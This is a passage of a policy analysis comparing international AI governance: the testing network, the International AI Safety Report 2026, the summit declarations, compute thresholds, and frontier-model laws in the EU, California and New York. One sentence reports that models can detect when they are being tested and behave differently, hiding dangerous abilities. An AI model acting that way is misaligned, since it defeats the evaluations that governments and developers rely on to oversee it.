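The network has concentrated on how to test models. For its first joint exercise, the British, American and Singaporean institutes ran the same kinds of test on Llama 3.1 405B and compared their results. They examined the model's general knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to make things up. A second exercise, in early 2025, tested models in ten languages. A third, that summer, looked at AI agents, including whether they leaked private information, helped with fraud or could carry out cyberattacks.

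This work made tests more comparable, which matters for shared thresholds because two institutes cannot agree on whether a model has crossed one if they get different results by wording the questions differently or giving it different tools. The exercises did not settle which results should cause concern. Meta had also published Llama's weights before the institutes tested it, so no release decision depended on the results.

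In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names. The new title describes the network's work fairly well and avoids a word that the American administration disliked.

### The International AI Safety Report

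The science report that governments requested at Bletchley has stayed closest to the original subject. Yoshua Bengio still leads it, with an independent team of writers. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit and the first full edition before the Paris summit.

The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, appeared in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. It moved closer to the Bletchley agenda at a time when the summits were moving away from it. The new edition concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and cites the Bletchley Declaration to explain this choice. It is narrower than the first edition, which had also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage.

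The panel of government advisers includes nominees from China, India, Kenya and Brazil, but its published list of countries omits the United States. Many of the writers and senior advisers work at American universities, and American developers reviewed drafts. The absence still matters because the report is meant to give governments a common set of facts, and most leading developers are American.

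The report says that the growing use of compute at run time "may challenge the effectiveness" of thresholds based on training compute. It treats this as one example of a larger mismatch between the best models, which improve noticeably from month to month, and major laws, which usually take years.

The report makes no policy recommendations, so it does not propose a measure to replace compute. It notes that thresholds for general-purpose AI draw on a combination of factors, including capabilities, impact, compute and the number of people a model reaches. It does not provide an agreed scientific answer to which models need attention.

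It does explain why the answer is difficult. Models can increasingly detect when they are being tested and may behave differently, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed before release. Leading companies also use more capable models internally than the public can access, so a government that examines only released models may miss the most capable ones. There is also no established procedure for checking a company's decision that a risk is acceptable before it releases a model.

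### Lost purpose or wider membership

| Summit | Support for the main statement | China | United States | Severe-risk thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Raised by some participants |
| Seoul, 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | Attended but did not sign | Signed | Planned |
| Paris, 2025 | About 60 countries | Signed | Did not sign | None agreed |
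| New Delhi, 2026 | 92 countries and organisations | Signed | Signed | None agreed |

According to TIME, the summits began as a place for governments to coordinate a response to threats from advanced AI. They have moved further from that aim since Seoul. The governments' most specific plan produced no thresholds, and the Brookings analysis finds that adoption and development replaced safety as the main theme. Companies also weakened their promises after governments stopped pressing the issue, although competition may have led them to do so anyway.

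The case for the later summits is that the early ones gave most of the world little say. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, but the figure is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Governments in those regions have good reason to care more about access than about models their citizens cannot use. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, made the related argument in his foreword to the report that for India and other developing countries, safety is closely tied to inclusion and capable institutions.

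Bletchley achieved less than its reputation suggests, since its declaration was not binding either. The technical work continued in the network and the science report, where experts may make more progress than heads of government would at a large public event.

But adding 60 countries besides the United States and China to a general declaration does little to replace the missing thresholds. Those two countries developed nearly nine in ten of the notable AI models of 2024, according to the same report, so an agreement on which frontier models are too dangerous would depend mostly on them. China has signed only statements that set no thresholds, and it did not join the Seoul plan to set them. The United States signed that plan under President Biden, but his successor has shown no interest in reviving it through the summits.

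## Have the G7 and the summits brought national rules closer together?

The American and European compute thresholds, which determine which models the rules cover, differed by a factor of ten in 2023 and still do. But developers' duties have become much more alike, since the EU, California and New York now all expect the largest developers to write a safety framework. The summits probably contributed to this, but judging by the documents, the companies and the states that copied one another contributed more.

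### Which models the rules cover

| Text | Date | Measure | Figure | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | Training compute | 10^26 operations (10^23 for biological models) | Yes, until January 2025 |
| G7 Hiroshima code | October 2023 | "Most advanced AI systems" | None | No |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Capabilities that match the best models, plus some dangerous narrow AI | None | No |
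| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | Capabilities that match the best general-purpose models | None | No |
| EU AI Act | July 2024 | Capabilities that match the best models, presumed from training compute | 10^25 operations | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | Training compute, plus revenue for the heavier duties | 10^26 operations; $500 million a year | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | March 2026 | The same as California's | The same as California's | From January 2027 |
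| Executive Order 14409 | June 2026 | Hacking ability | Classified | No |
| FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | Training compute, plus revenue and spending for the heavier duties | 10^26 operations; two financial tiers | Not passed |

Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and offers it in Europe and the United States.

- **EU AI Act:** The law presumes that the model poses systemic risk, because its compute is five times the threshold.
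- **Executive Order 14110:** The developer would not have had to report the model, which used half the threshold.
- **SB 53:** California does not cover the model, whatever the developer earns.
- **RAISE Act:** New York will not cover it either, for the same reason.
- **FRONTIER Act:** The bill would leave it out too.
- **Executive Order 14409:** Only the government can tell, because the hacking threshold is secret.
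- **Hiroshima code:** The developer decides for itself whether the model is among the most advanced.
- **Bletchley Declaration:** The model counts as frontier AI if it is as good as the best ones, but the developer acquires no duties.
- **Seoul commitments:** The developer has to apply its safety framework only if it signed and the model is as good as the best ones.

The American and European figures cannot have come from the G7 or the summits, because none of their texts contains one. The use of compute seems to have spread from the United States to Europe. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls President Biden's order "the first living example of a compute threshold". According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, EU negotiators used the order's figure as a benchmark while working on their own rules. They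 adopted the measure but set the threshold ten times lower.

California's legislature later adopted the American threshold in SB 53, although it had the European figure available. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the EU AI Act among the bill's inspirations, along with SB 1047 and the state's expert report, and quotes a passage of that report describing the European threshold. The legislature also dropped a plan to let the state's attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, a power closer to the European Commission's.

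Definitions within the US have converged. New York's amendments replaced its original definition of a frontier model with California's, almost word for word, according to the law firm Cooley's analysis, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

An international threshold could still influence California's law. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires the state's Department of Technology to consider similar thresholds in international standards when it makes its yearly recommendations on the law's definitions, and to align with a federal definition if that fits the law's purposes. The law doesn't define "international standards", but a threshold agreed by the G7 might qualify. Neither the G7 nor the summits have produced such a threshold so far.

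### How the safety framework became law

METR notes that companies began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. The Seoul summit probably helped these frameworks spread, though they existed before it. Far more companies had one by December 2025 than before Bletchley, but some would presumably have written one without a summit.

The EU's Code of Practice then made the framework part of the usual way to comply with the AI Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a signatory to define tiers of risk, describe the safeguards each tier would require, and estimate when its models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far. The signatory must confirm the framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business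 days of confirming it.

Tiers with safeguards attached closely resemble what companies promised at Seoul, but the evidence that those promises influenced the code is less specific. The AI Act directs the code's drafters to consider international approaches. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says that such approaches and industry best practice informed the drafters' work, but it does not identify which approaches they used. The final text cites the AI Act itself as the legal basis for the framework commitment.

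The code has one explicit link to the summits. When signatories list the risks their model might pose, they must consider relevant information from bodies that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose. The code gives the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which grew out of an agreement at Seoul, as an example of such a body. If the AI Office endorsed the network, signatories would have to consider its relevant findings in their risk assessments under EU law.

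California's legislature was more open about where its framework requirement came from. It wrote in SB 53's opening findings that the major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice", but that some reported too little or too inconsistently. This is good evidence that a voluntary practice became a legal duty. The statute doesn't mention the Seoul summit or the G7, though Seoul may have helped make the practice common enough to be described this way.

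The link between the Bletchley summit and California legislation is better documented. Governments at Bletchley requested the *International AI Safety Report*, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* builds directly on it to describe what models can do and what risks they pose. SB 53's findings endorse the principles in the California report. The Assembly committee's staff also cited the international report and repeated its warning that governments may have to act before they have strong evidence.

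California got an account of the risks through this route, but not a definition of a frontier model. Its interest in safety plans began earlier. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit and before any version of the science report came out. The bill's final version would have required detailed safety protocols, so California would probably have considered something like SB 53 without the summits.

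California's influence on New York is easier to trace. Cooley describes New York's framework requirements as copied from SB 53. But the two laws also came closer partly because amendments weakened New York's. The amendments removed an annual independent audit, a ban on releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and protections for whistleblowers. They also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. California does protect whistleblowers, so New York's law would have been stronger if it had copied California on that point.

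The FRONTIER Act would extend the framework requirement nationwide. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, a company's framework would have to incorporate widely accepted national, international and industry approaches. Its drafters clearly had the state laws in mind, since they meant the bill to displace them. The reference to international approaches is too general to trace to any particular G7 or summit text.

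California can penalise a large developer that breaks its own safety framework, whereas companies face no penalty for breaking the promises they made at Seoul. But SB 53 keeps one weakness of those promises, because it lets the developer rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The EU code is stricter, because signatories commit to keeping their frameworks "state-of-the-art" and their models' systemic risks acceptable.

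### How much the duties have in common

CSIS compared nine frontier AI documents up to June 2026: six state laws and bills, the safety chapter of the EU code, the Seoul commitments, and Anthropic's proposal for a transparency law. All nine call for a safety framework that is published in some form, an assessment of the model's risks, and measures to reduce them. This agreement is real, but some resemblance was likely because CSIS picked texts that were already about frontier safety.

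The details differ more. All the American bills in the comparison focus on weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes committed with little human control, and most add loss of control over a model. The EU also includes large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights. Independent evaluation is the most contested duty. Illinois requires outside audits, California and New York only ask companies to describe their use of outside evaluators, and the EU code requires outside evaluators with some exceptions.

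Researchers disagree on how far the EU code goes beyond what companies already did. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, an Oxford study, searched the safety policies and model reports of more than a dozen companies for passages relevant to each measure in the code's third draft. CSIS says the study found a great deal of alignment between company practice and the draft. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the final safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice.

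Both can be right, because a company may have a paragraph on a subject without doing what the code requires. That would fit the low scores that Stelling and colleagues gave company frameworks.

### The same people in every room

CSIS argues that the governments' rules evolved together because the same companies, researchers and campaign groups worked on them between late 2023 and 2025. It doubts that any one government exported its rules to the others.

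Several of the same experts contributed to both the California report and the EU code. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the *International AI Safety Report* and supported SB 1047, reviewed a draft of the California report and chaired the EU code's working group on reducing technical risks. Rishi Bommasani was a lead writer of the California report and vice-chair of the EU group on transparency. Anka Reuel helped write the California report and Markus Anderljung reviewed it; both were vice-chairs of another EU working group. Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI also gave their views to regulators on both sides of the Atlantic.

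This explains the pattern well. If the summits had been the main cause, governments would probably have borrowed the summits' definitions as well as the companies' frameworks. They agree most on the part that companies had already developed and could accept. CSIS also finds that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that matched existing practice became law. Bills that start out different can end up alike if the same industry opposes the same clauses in each. For example, SB 53 and the RAISE Act both lost their independent audits before they were final.

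The summits could still have had an effect, because they gave some of the shared experts their position. Bengio was already famous, but a request made at Bletchley put him in charge of a report that dozens of governments supported and California used. Without the summits, the same people might have met elsewhere and written similar rules. Nobody can test that, so the evidence supports at most the claim that the summits helped spread an idea that companies had started.

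### The Hiroshima code and the EU code

The case for the G7 is weaker. The Hiroshima code came out 20 months before the EU code and covers many of the same subjects, including testing before release, protection of model weights and a published policy on risk. The European think tank interface lists the Hiroshima process and the summits among the initiatives that came before the EU code, but this shows only the order of events, not that the drafters took anything from the G7. The CSIS comparison does not include the Hiroshima code.

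A company that had followed the Hiroshima code and reported to the OECD would still have a lot to do before it could sign the EU's safety chapter. It would need to define and justify its risk tiers, forecast when it will reach the next tier, and give the AI Office access to its unredacted framework. It would also have to meet deadlines for reporting incidents, which the G7 did not set. The overlap in subjects might save the company some writing, but its OECD report would not count as compliance.

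### Does one government accept compliance with another's rules?

No G7 government appears to treat compliance with another member's frontier AI rules as compliance with its own. The nearest thing is a provision in California's SB 53, which New York copied. It lets a developer meet the state's incident-reporting duty by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as at least roughly as strict. In California, a developer that chooses this route and then breaks the federal rule also breaks state law. The provision doesn't cover foreign rules, so a report to the EU's AI Office wouldn't qualify.

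If thieves stole a frontier model's weights and used the model in an attack that killed someone, the developer would have to report these events to three authorities on different schedules. New York would require a report within 72 hours and California within 15 days, though both would require one within 24 hours if more people were in imminent danger. The EU code, according to CSIS, allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

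Companies can reduce this duplication themselves. California lets them include the information it requires about a new model in a larger document, such as the technical report that developers usually publish with a release. Cooley thinks a single compliance programme could cover both California and New York if it allows for the differences between their laws.

International technical standards could eventually do more. Signatories of the EU code may be able to rely on them where they overlap with it, and California requires large developers to explain how they use them. A detailed standard for safety frameworks could therefore bring practice in the EU and California closer together without any change in the law, but the G7 code is too vague to serve as that standard.

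### Other channels

Some coordination now takes place outside the G7 and the summits. On 25 September 2026, after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported. The next exchange was due by November.

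A definition shared by these two countries would matter a great deal, because they develop most of the leading models. But an incident channel doesn't require one. One government can warn the other that an AI system is attacking hospitals without knowing how much compute was used to train it. The channel could make a crisis less dangerous without changing either country's rules.

The United Nations has a broader but slower process. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Under the resolution, the panel must write annual reports that inform policy without prescribing it, so it is unlikely to set a threshold. The UN's advantage is that it includes governments from the Global South. CSIS notes that people from the Global South were conspicuously absent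 from the process that produced today's frontier rules. However, according to the Brookings analysis of the New Delhi summit, the US government still opposes formal global institutions for AI. Without American cooperation, the UN would have little influence over most of the companies concerned.
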